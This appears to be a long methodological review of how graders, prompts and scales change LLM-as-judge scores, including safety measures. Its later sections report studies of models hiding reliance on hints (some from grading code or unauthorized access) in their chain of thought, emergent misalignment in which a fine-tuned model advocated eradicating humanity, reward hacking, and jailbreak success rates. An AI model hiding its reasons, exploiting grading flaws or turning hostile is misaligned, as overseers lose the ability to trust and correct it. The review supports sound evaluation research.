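| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The choice of scale affected toxicity scores more than the choice of grader did, but not after the researchers removed the −3 to 3 scale. Zero is the midpoint of that scale, but it also suggests "neutral". A grader that gives a harmless sentence a 0 instead of a −3 has in effect rated it moderately toxic. A scale from −5 to 5 caused no such problem when Kim and colleagues used it to rate answer quality, perhaps because a zero for quality doesn't suggest a good answer.

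The −3 to 3 scale also affected the graders unequally. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.06 points on the other three scales, the smallest of any grader, but its gap reached 0.76 in one design with the −3 to 3 scale. Qwen 3.8 27B had an average gap of 0.23 points with or without that scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced this effect.

No grader was consistently closest to the human ratings. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different graders came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two others. Ranks exaggerate small differences between good graders, but these results still show that a test with one prompt and one scale cannot establish which grader is best in general.

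### Nine prompting strategies in 27 languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) varied the instructions much more. Four open-weight models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B) graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and math solutions from 1 to 5, producing about 1.07 million scores across 27 languages.

The simplest of the nine strategies, called zero-shot, gave the grader a rubric and no examples. Others added examples of good and bad work, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or an instruction to act as a professional evaluator. Some changed the language, for instance by translating the instructions into the language of the answer. The rubric was meant to stay the same throughout. Not every strategy suited every task, so the design is fully crossed only within each task.

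The table below shows each factor's share of the variation in scores (eta squared). The researchers estimated the share for language separately, so the rows should not be added together.

| Source | All tasks | Summaries | Questions | Math | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 8.7% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% | 0.6% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Grader-by-strategy | 5.6% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 1.7% |
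| Language | 4.3% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 32.5% |

Across all tasks, the grader accounts for about seven times as much variation as the strategy, but this comparison understates how much instructions matter. The strategy's 1.2% is its average effect across the four graders, so if a strategy raises one grader's scores and lowers another's, the two effects cancel. A team that keeps one grader and changes the prompt will see both the strategy effect and the interaction, which together account for about 6.8% of the variation. If it instead keeps the prompt and changes the grader, it will see about 14.3%, roughly twice as much.

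The overall figures also depend on the mix of tasks. About nine tenths of the items were translations or questions, and fewer than one in ten were summaries, the task where the grader mattered most. The math shares come from only 160 problems.

### One change of prompt, opposite effects

Translating the instructions into the language of the answer gives the clearest example of the interaction. Compared with zero-shot prompting in English, it raised the average score Gemma gave by 0.83 points but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. The average change across the four graders was about 0.05 points, so reporting only that average would make translation appear to have almost no effect.

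| Language of the answers | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Gemma's scores rose partly because they were unusually low with the zero-shot prompt. With that prompt, its scores for answers to questions averaged 2.29 out of 5, even though people had written those answers as correct references. With the other strategies, its scores were in the same range as the other graders'. Almost any change from the zero-shot prompt would therefore have raised its scores, and this combination of grader and prompt probably accounts for a good part of the interaction.

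Almost all of Aya's decrease comes from Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Persian. In the other 15 languages, its average change was close to zero. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translation could explain the results for the three African languages. This is less likely for Persian, where Mehrabi and colleagues used a verified prompt and Aya still lost 1.19 points while Gemma gained 1.25.

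The translated prompts may also differ from the English ones in content. The Catalan example describes the grader as an expert and tells it to give one score, while the English zero-shot prompt tells it to score each criterion first. But such differences cannot explain why the same prompt had opposite effects on two graders.

Human ratings of machine translations into African languages provide some independent support for the interaction. Of all the prompting strategies, translating the instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings (0.455) and Aya its lowest (0.219). Gemma's low starting scores cannot explain this, because shifting all scores by the same amount does not change a correlation.

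### How widely the interaction varies

Other experiments suggest that averaging across graders often hides larger effects. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, compares three prompts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category of verdict equal weight. The choice of prompt changed the average macro-F1 across graders and languages by at most 2.5 points on any criterion. For a single grader in a single language, the best and worst prompts were 5.5 to 9.6 points apart on average. Some of that gap is due to chance, since the best and worst of three noisy results will always differ. The strongest graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, varied by less than one point on average.

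Rewording the prompt can also change a grader's scores much more on one task than on another. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five graders five paraphrases of each prompt and measured agreement between the scores with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When gpt-oss-120b judged whether answers were correct, its kappa was 0.85, close to the 0.89 the researchers found when they repeated identical prompts. Its kappa was 0.15, the lowest of the five graders, when it judged whether a reply was interesting.

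Kappa probably makes some of these results look worse than they are. It can fall towards zero when most answers get the same score, even if the graders mostly agree, as Mehrabi and colleagues found in their data. Some paraphrases also changed the question slightly. With one prompt, the grader judges whether a reply is understandable, and with another, whether it is clear and easy to comprehend, which is arguably a higher standard.

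The effect of changing the instructions may also depend on the evaluated model. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests graders for AI agents that use software tools. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3-3B, the effect differed in size, and on hard tasks it reversed. Both the grader and the evaluated model changed between these two tests, so the results cannot show which one caused the difference.

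Better instructions can still help every grader. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a bank of rubrics developed with one grader and then tested with five. All five were most accurate with these rubrics, averaging 80.6%, compared with 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics that the graders wrote themselves. When the average improvement is as large as 23 points, graders can differ considerably in how much they benefit and still do best with the same instructions. The prompting strategies in the multilingual study had much smaller average effects, so their ranking is more likely to change from one grader to another.

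### The missing comparison between evaluated models

Neither of the two October experiments shows that the grader matters more than the evaluated model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and sentences from Grok 4.1, and did not rank any evaluated models. Most of the answers in the study by Mehrabi and colleagues were references written by people. If every answer is good, quality varies little, so differences between graders can make up a large share of the small total variation in scores.

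The translation results show how much the choice of answers affects these shares. About three quarters of the translation items came from SSA-MTE, a dataset of output from real translation systems. Excluding it raised the grader's share of the variation from 0.6% to 4.8% and the interaction's share from 1.7% to 11.4%, and lowered the share for language from 32.5% to 3.0%.

The grader's share may not be small even when answers vary in quality. Mehrabi and colleagues also had three of the graders score real system outputs from another collection, AfroBench. The scores were more spread out than for the human references, but the range of the graders' averages also grew, from 0.11 points to 0.36.

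A smaller experiment, reported in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), evaluated two models. Yorke kept the answers of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and had GPT-4.1 compare them under eight sets of instructions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini is ahead. The average was 53.45 with the default instructions. When Yorke asked for only a verdict, without reasoning, and removed several related instructions, the average fell by 4.09 points to 49.36, erasing GPT-4.1 mini's lead. It fell mainly because GPT-4.1 declared far more ties.

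Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the default instructions lowered the score by 3.97 points, an effect about as large as that of changing the instructions. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.18 points, much less than changing the instructions did, although 38.3% of the individual outcomes changed. Repeating the default setup with GPT-4.1 changed 21.2% of them.

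Yorke tested Claude and Gemini only once each, five months earlier and with the default instructions, so the experiment cannot measure whether the effect of the instructions depends on the grader. Yorke also chose GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini because their published comparison was close to 50%. A four-point change would not change the winner between two models that were 20 points apart.

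## Safety and alignment rates that move with the grader

Studies often report safety results as a single percentage, such as the share of answers that were misaligned or harmful. The grader's rule determines which answers count, so two studies can use the same name for percentages that measure different things.

### How often models admit to using a hint

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor this text for signs of bad behavior, which works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the answer. A common test of faithfulness gives the model a question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

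Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the result depends on that last check. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions with five types of hint and changed their answer to match the hint in 10,276 cases. Young applied three classifiers to all these cases.

| Classifier | How it decides | Cases that count as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | Looks for explicit references to the hint, using 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
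| Pipeline | Uses the same patterns, then a majority vote of three language models on the cases the patterns miss | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

Sampling error can't explain these gaps. The pipeline's rate and Sonnet's are 12.9 points apart, and each has a 95% confidence interval less than two points wide.

The order of the models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), describes the rankings as stable across both classifiers. That description seems too strong for the middle of the list, although Seed-1.6-Flash came last under all three classifiers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was always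 in the top two.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The gap depends heavily on the type of hint. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to someone such as a professor, and a consistency hint tells the model that it gave this answer earlier. The other three types place the answer in the question's metadata, in grading code or in information obtained through unauthorized access.

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only the pipeline says faithful | Only Sonnet says faithful | Cohen's kappa |
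|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The table omits the pattern search because Young's published overall rate for it, 74.4%, conflicts with the rate of about 82% implied by the figures for each hint type.

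Sycophancy hints make up a fifth of the cases but account for about two thirds of the overall gap between the pipeline and Sonnet. The two classifiers agree on these hints barely more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.06). The pipeline labels cases "faithful" so often that it would match Sonnet on about 54% of cases by chance, and it matched on 56.5%.

But the disagreement follows a pattern. The pipeline accepted 1,095 of the 1,097 sycophancy cases that Sonnet accepted. This is what we would expect if both classifiers require a mention of the hint and Sonnet also requires something more.

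In one of Young's examples, a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts the case as faithful because it finds a reference to the professor. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason for the answer. The two classifiers can both be right because they measure different constructs: whether the chain of thought mentions the hint, and whether it presents the answer as relying on the hint. Young had no human labels, and such labels would settle the matter only if the annotators were told which construct to use.

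If a developer wants to alert a human reviewer to a suspicious influence, a mention of the hint may be enough. The stricter test makes more sense for checking whether models explain themselves honestly. Every model in these cases had switched to the hinted answer, so a chain of thought that credits only independent analysis is probably misleading.

The distinction doesn't explain every disagreement. With metadata hints, Sonnet was the more generous classifier, partly because it accepted vague references such as one to the "expected format". With grading-code hints, the classifiers disagreed on 19% of the cases, but most of those disagreements canceled out in the average, leaving the two rates only 2.9 points apart. Similar rates are therefore weak evidence that two graders counted the same behavior.

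Other researchers use different criteria. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) requires a stated commitment to act on a preference, not just an acknowledgment of it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) looks for admissions that a model is exploiting a flaw in its task, and concludes that it is often ambiguous whether a chain of thought contains one. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares acknowledgment of a cue with the cue's causal influence inside the model. The correlation was close to zero, but with only about 30 cases, the relationship remains unresolved.

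Comparing rates between papers is even riskier. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. On Young's data, the same model scored 74.8% with Sonnet as the classifier and 94.8% with the pipeline. The two studies also used different prompts and model versions, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. But a reader who saw only 39% and 94.8% might conclude that the model had become much more honest.

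### Emergent misalignment and its cutoff

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a developer trains a model on a narrow task. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some advocated eradicating humanity.

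Most later studies have kept the original scoring method. A grader rates each answer twice from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. The coherence score should keep confused or meaningless text from counting as misalignment. The usual formula is:

misalignment rate = coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 / all coherent answers

An answer is coherent if its coherence score is above 50. This cutoff and the alignment cutoff of 30 are both conventions, and nothing about human values puts the line between misaligned and acceptable answers at 30.

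In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested how much the misalignment rate depends on the grader. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmless examples of unpopular tastes in subjects such as art and music, then collected 1,200 answers to eight questions. The misalignment rate was 3.72% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 8.02% with GPT-5-mini on the same answers.

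For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 4.01% for models that another team trained on deliberately misaligned code. Depending on the grader, training on harmless opinions about art therefore looks either slightly safer than training on that code or twice as harmful. A change of grader like this one would also move a model across the 6% limit above which *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) labels a model "dangerous".

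### Scores of exactly 30

Whether a borderline score counts as misaligned can matter even more than the choice of grader. Gupta and colleagues also rescored answers from a model that another team had trained on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.87% when only scores below 30 counted and 42.00% when scores of exactly 30 counted too, so about 15% of the coherent answers must have scored exactly 30.

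| Training data | Grader and scoring method | Below 30 counts | 30 or below counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o-mini, single score | 26.87% | 42.00% |
| Legal | GPT-4o-mini, weighted score | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o-mini, single score | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o-mini, weighted score | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5-mini, single score | 8.02% | 12.87% |

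Graders tend to give round numbers, as the experiments with rating scales showed, so many scores fall exactly on a round-number cutoff. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, counting scores of exactly 30 as well as those below it changed GPT-4o-mini's result by 5.9 points, while the change of grader made a difference of 4.3 points. This choice also affects the gap between graders. GPT-5-mini's rate is more than double GPT-4o-mini's if only scores below 30 count, but only about a third higher if 30 counts too.

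A weighted score avoids the boundary problem. The researcher averages all the numbers the grader might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If a grader assigns a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 20, the weighted score is 26. If it assigns 50% each to 30 and 40, the score is 35. Weighted scores almost never equal exactly 30, so including or excluding 30 makes almost no difference to the rate.

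Weighting makes the result more stable, but the cutoff is still arbitrary. Weighting also requires the grader's probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-5-mini, so the comparison between the two graders uses single scores.

### Different measures with the same cutoff

Two papers that both use a cutoff of 30 can still calculate different rates because they treat refusals differently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) counts a refusal as an aligned answer, while *Trait-space Monitoring* excludes refusals from the calculation. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 10 are misaligned and 40 are refusals. Its misalignment rate is 10% under the first rule and 17% under the second. If the model refused 20 more of the harmless questions and still gave 10 misaligned answers, the first rate would stay at 10% and the second would rise to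 25%.

The grading prompts also set different standards. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a prompt that describes a perfect answer as "helpful, safe, ethical", so an answer that is harmless but useless could lose points. Gupta and colleagues used a prompt that doesn't mention helpfulness. It warns that the model might be harmful and stresses that the grader should not miss harmful cases.

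Domingues and colleagues try to solve the problem by replacing the single misalignment rate with separate rates for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and anti-human sentiment. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and a rubric for each behavior. They found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ considerably in which behaviors had become more common.

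EMERGE also treats refusals differently depending on the behavior being tested. It counts refusing a dangerous request as aligned, but excludes refusals from hallucination tests because they contain no claim to check. Two graders score every answer, and EMERGE calculates the change from before to after training for each grader, then averages the two changes. This avoids assuming that a score of 40 from one grader is equivalent to a 40 from the other. However, EMERGE still uses the conventional cutoffs of 30 and 50, so its rates can also depend on where those cutoffs are set.

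### When the direction survives

A conclusion about whether a rate rose or fell can be much more robust than the rate itself. Africa and Mani studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated attempts. In one analysis, they compared misalignment rates before and after this training in 75 runs and recalculated the rates with five cutoffs. GPT-4o graded all the answers.

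| Cutoff | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

Misalignment fell after consistency training in at least 96% of runs at every cutoff, but the average reduction was four times as large at a cutoff of 40 as at 20. A higher cutoff counts more answers as misaligned both before and after training, so much of the cutoff's effect cancels out when the two are compared.

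The five cutoffs probably amount to three separate tests. The results are identical at 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40, which suggests GPT-4o gave almost no scores between the multiples of ten. If so, raising the cutoff from 30 to 35 has the same effect as counting scores of exactly 30.

The effect was also unusually consistent across the 75 runs. Misalignment fell in 72% of the 160 runs in Africa and Mani's main analysis. Two of the seven training methods had almost no average effect, and a new cutoff could more easily reverse such a small effect. Because GPT-4o was the only grader, the analysis doesn't show what would happen with a different one.

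### Attack success rates under two evaluators

An attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts for which the grader labels the evaluated model's answer harmful. Companies often get this figure from a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends many test prompts to a model and scores the answers automatically.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) changed only the part of a scanner that decides whether an attack succeeded. They ran 25 categories of tests from Garak, a popular open-source scanner, on three models and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's evaluators follow fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with those of Grok-4.1, which they gave a general rubric for attack success.

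The two evaluators disagreed on 1.3% to 97% of responses, depending on the category. The rate was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. The success rates may differ by less, because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as an independent check to estimate which evaluator was more accurate. Across the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators did 72% of the time. In the category with 97% disagreement, Garak's evaluator agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 2% of responses. Random guessing would agree far more often, so the fixed rule and the rubric probably define success in nearly opposite ways.

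Garak's rules agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than the language model did in four categories, in one case by nine points. A fixed rule may work well when success means that specific text appears in the response. Replacing only 17 of the evaluators gave slightly higher accuracy than replacing all of them.

The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to ±33%, but this is a worst-case figure rather than an observed change. Erez and colleagues set each category's range equal to the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so the success rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction.

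### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. A medical researcher, for example, would not compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

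Published comparisons can fail the first condition by allowing one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The higher figure came from selecting the best of 392 responses to each request, and the lower one from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts would be about 98%. A reader therefore needs to know how many attempts each rate is based on.

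Multiple attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a grader that wrongly flags 1% of unsuccessful responses. With 50 attempts per request, it would report success on about 39.5% of requests even if every response was harmless. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

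The second condition can fail even if the same grader scores both systems with equal accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly, but its labels give success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The counts below follow from those figures.

| Per 100 answers | System A | System B |
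|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the grader flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the grader flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader misses more harmful answers from system A and raises more false alarms on system B. A single accuracy figure hides this grader-by-model interaction. Such interactions can also occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behavior, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each evaluated system and attack method.

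If the grader's error rates are the same for both systems, the comparison is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the reported rate then implies:

reported difference = (share of harmful answers flagged − share of harmless answers flagged) × true difference

With system A's error rates, the first part is 0.76 − 0.16 = 0.6, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as a 6-point difference in the same direction.

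Some conclusions hold when the grader changes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares attack success rates between pairs of test conditions, then rescores the stored responses with a stricter grader. In one pair, the rates fell from 79% and 32% to 68% and 21%, so the difference stayed at 47 points. In another, the difference grew from 15 to 24 points. In every pair, the same condition had the higher rate under both graders.

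*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar comparison. It tested eight systems with ordinary harmful requests and with adversarial versions of the same requests, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The graders tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, which probably inflated both figures. The difference between the figures is less sensitive to such errors if they are equally common in both conditions, but they may not be, since adversarial prompts can change the style of a response. Three of the systems appeared safer under attack than without it, and the paper lists the evaluator's behavior as one possible reason.

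### Prompts that aren't harmful and criteria for each question

Poor test prompts can also make a rate misleading, even when the grader applies its rule correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 prompts in the political activities category, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% for that category on two OpenAI models, but in many of those "successes" both the question and the answer may have been reasonable.

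Even when prompts are clearly harmful, a general instruction to judge whether an attack succeeded leaves the grader to decide what counts as success. One grader may require complete and usable information, while another may count any answer that isn't a refusal. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of such attacks and found that their evaluation systems lacked case-specific criteria. The paper's benchmark gives the grader detailed guidelines for every question.

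These guidelines reduced the variance between evaluators by at least 76%, so the standard deviation fell by about half or more. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from unclear standards. But closer agreement doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate, because detailed guidelines can lead every grader to the same mistake, as the rewritten HarmBench rubric apparently did. It is worth reading a sample of the graded responses before relying on the rate.

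## Designing a test that separates grader, instructions and model

A team can measure these effects in its own evaluation by crossing graders, instructions and evaluated models in one experiment. The team saves the models' answers, chooses the graders and instruction wordings, and has every grader score every answer with every wording. It also repeats some of the gradings, decides on the analysis in advance and then fits a statistical model to the grades. Grading accounts for most of the cost. For example, five models that each answer 100 questions produce 500 answers, and grading each answer with four graders and three wordings produces 6,000 grades.

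### Saving the answers and choosing what to vary

The evaluated models answer all the questions before grading starts, and every grader scores the same stored text. If the models answered again for each grader, score differences could come from the answers as well as the graders. The team should also keep the graders' raw output. Sunkavalli did this in the essay audit and set a rule in advance for invalid scores. On a scale that allowed only multiples of 40, a score of 100 became 80, and the original score was kept.

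The test should use graders that the team would have accepted for the real evaluation. Including a deliberately weak grader exaggerates the effect of grader choice, and using several versions of the same model can understate it.

The wordings should also be realistic alternatives that ask for the same judgment. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that two experts have confirmed are equivalent. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires every version to have the same task or rubric, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Kishore would let the output format vary, but one of Messing's experiments, on a multiple-choice test with an answer key (MMLU), supports the stricter rule. One of the five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Among the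 other four, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including the fifth and marking its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that to 70%.

### Crossing and repeating the gradings

Designs that are cheaper than a full crossed design leave some of the effects mixed together.

| Design | What the team cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Each evaluated model has its own grader | A better model and a more lenient grader |
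| One grader with one wording scores every model | A better model and one that this configuration favors |
| Grader A uses wording 1 and grader B uses wording 2 | The effect of the grader and the effect of the wording |
| Several graders all use one wording | A grader's usual severity and its reaction to that wording |
| Every combination appears once, without repeats | A grader's consistent reaction to an answer under one wording and chance |

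Adding more questions doesn't solve the first four problems. A Bayesian model may still produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the researcher's prior assumptions about effects that the data cannot separate.

Using a single grader with a single wording can also give false confidence. Messing used three graders and five wordings to judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and took the average over all 15 configurations as the target. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one configuration covered this target at a reasonable rate with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs. The extra data narrowed the intervals, but they were still centered on that configuration's own average.

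The repeats can cover a small random sample. Grading 50 of the example's 500 answers two more times with all 12 configurations would add 1,200 grades. Sunkavalli instead saved money on the wordings, using a second version of the rubric on only 250 of the Portuguese essays and 350 of the English ones. That was enough to show that the graders' order of severity was similar under both Portuguese versions (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably between the two English versions (0.56).

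A provider might also update a grader partway through the test. To catch such changes, Sunkavalli had every grader score the same 12 essays at the start, midpoint and end.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A crossed experiment produces many results, and some will look striking by chance. Messing gives a formula for what happens if a developer tries several configurations and reports only the best score:

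expected inflation = expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws × standard deviation between configurations

If scores from different grading configurations vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it therefore raises the score by about 0.6 points without any improvement in the evaluated model.

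Before seeing any grades, the team should write down the main comparison, the statistical model, how it will treat unreadable grades and the minimum effect size that would count as a finding. Sunkavalli's audit shows why the minimum effect size matters. It ranked graders by their agreement with human scores, and 16 pairs swapped places after an adjustment for severity. The largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance, so Sunkavalli reported that the test had found no reliable change.

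One prediction in the audit's plan was too vague. Sunkavalli predicted that the graders would match the accuracy of a second human rater but didn't say how many of the four English essay sets this had to hold for. The best grader matched it on one set. Sunkavalli disclosed the ambiguity and counted the prediction as unsupported.

### A regression model for ordered scores

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, provides a framework for the last step. It uses Bayesian regression to estimate the graders' effects and the evaluated models' quality at the same time. All its examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how real graders behave.

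Scores from 1 to 10 have a clear order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Moving from 9 to 10 could require a much larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. The framework therefore assumes that each score reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, which a series of cutpoints divides into the 10 visible scores. If φ is the position and *c*ⱼ is the cutpoint above score *j*, then:

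log-odds(score ≤ *j*) = *c*ⱼ − φ

A higher φ makes high scores more likely. The basic model for φ adds up the effects of the grader and the evaluated model:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

With one AI grader and one human grader, the grader variable is +1 for the AI and −1 for the human, so the AI's score minus the human's is 2β₁ on the hidden scale. If β₁ is −0.25, the AI grader's scores are 0.5 lower than the human's on that scale. The same coding applies to two evaluated models.

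Suppose there are only three possible grades, with cutpoints at −1 and 1. If an answer has a φ of 0 under the human grader, it has a 27% chance of the top grade. The stricter AI grader lowers φ to −0.5 and the chance to 18%. For an excellent answer with a φ of 5, the same severity lowers the chance only from 98% to 97%, because the answer is far above the highest cutpoint. Someone comparing average scores could mistake this pattern for a bias towards the better model, but the ordered-score model can explain it with a single level of severity.

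To test for real favoritism, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and model:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model)

In their example, a researcher suspects that grader A favors model A because they come from the same family. She adds grader B, which comes from model B's family, and checks whether grader A's β₃ is higher for model A than for model B. This comparison has a weakness. Raising β₃ for model A under every grader and lowering the model effect to compensate would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the split between the two terms depends partly on the priors. Comparing the gaps between the models avoids this problem:

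favoritism contrast = [grader A's gap between models A and B] − [grader B's gap between models A and B]

The MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues are a real example, measured in points instead of units on the hidden scale. The GPT grader scored the GPT model 0.47 points above Gemini, while the Gemini grader scored it 0.17 points below, so the contrast is 0.64. This contrast alone isn't enough to tell which grader is biased. But the other three graders scored the GPT model 0.11 to 0.19 points below Gemini, which suggests that the GPT grader is the unusual one.

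When there are many graders, Dubois and colleagues use a hierarchical model. It estimates one average severity for human graders and another for AI graders, and treats each grader as a variation on its group's average. The model pulls its estimate for a grader with few scores towards that average, so a small sample doesn't make the grader look extremely harsh or lenient. Later examples add terms for individual questions and for answer length. Terms for questions and answers are important in a crossed experiment because 12 grades of one answer contain less information about the AI being evaluated than grades of 12 different answers. The institute's open-source HiBayes package includes all the paper's statistical models.

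### How to read the intervals

The analysis gives a 95% credible interval for each effect, which has a 95% probability of containing the effect if the statistical model and its priors are reasonable. An interval from −0.9 to −0.3 for the AI grader's score minus the human's would be strong evidence that the AI grader is stricter. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 would leave the direction unclear, but would not show that the graders are equivalent.

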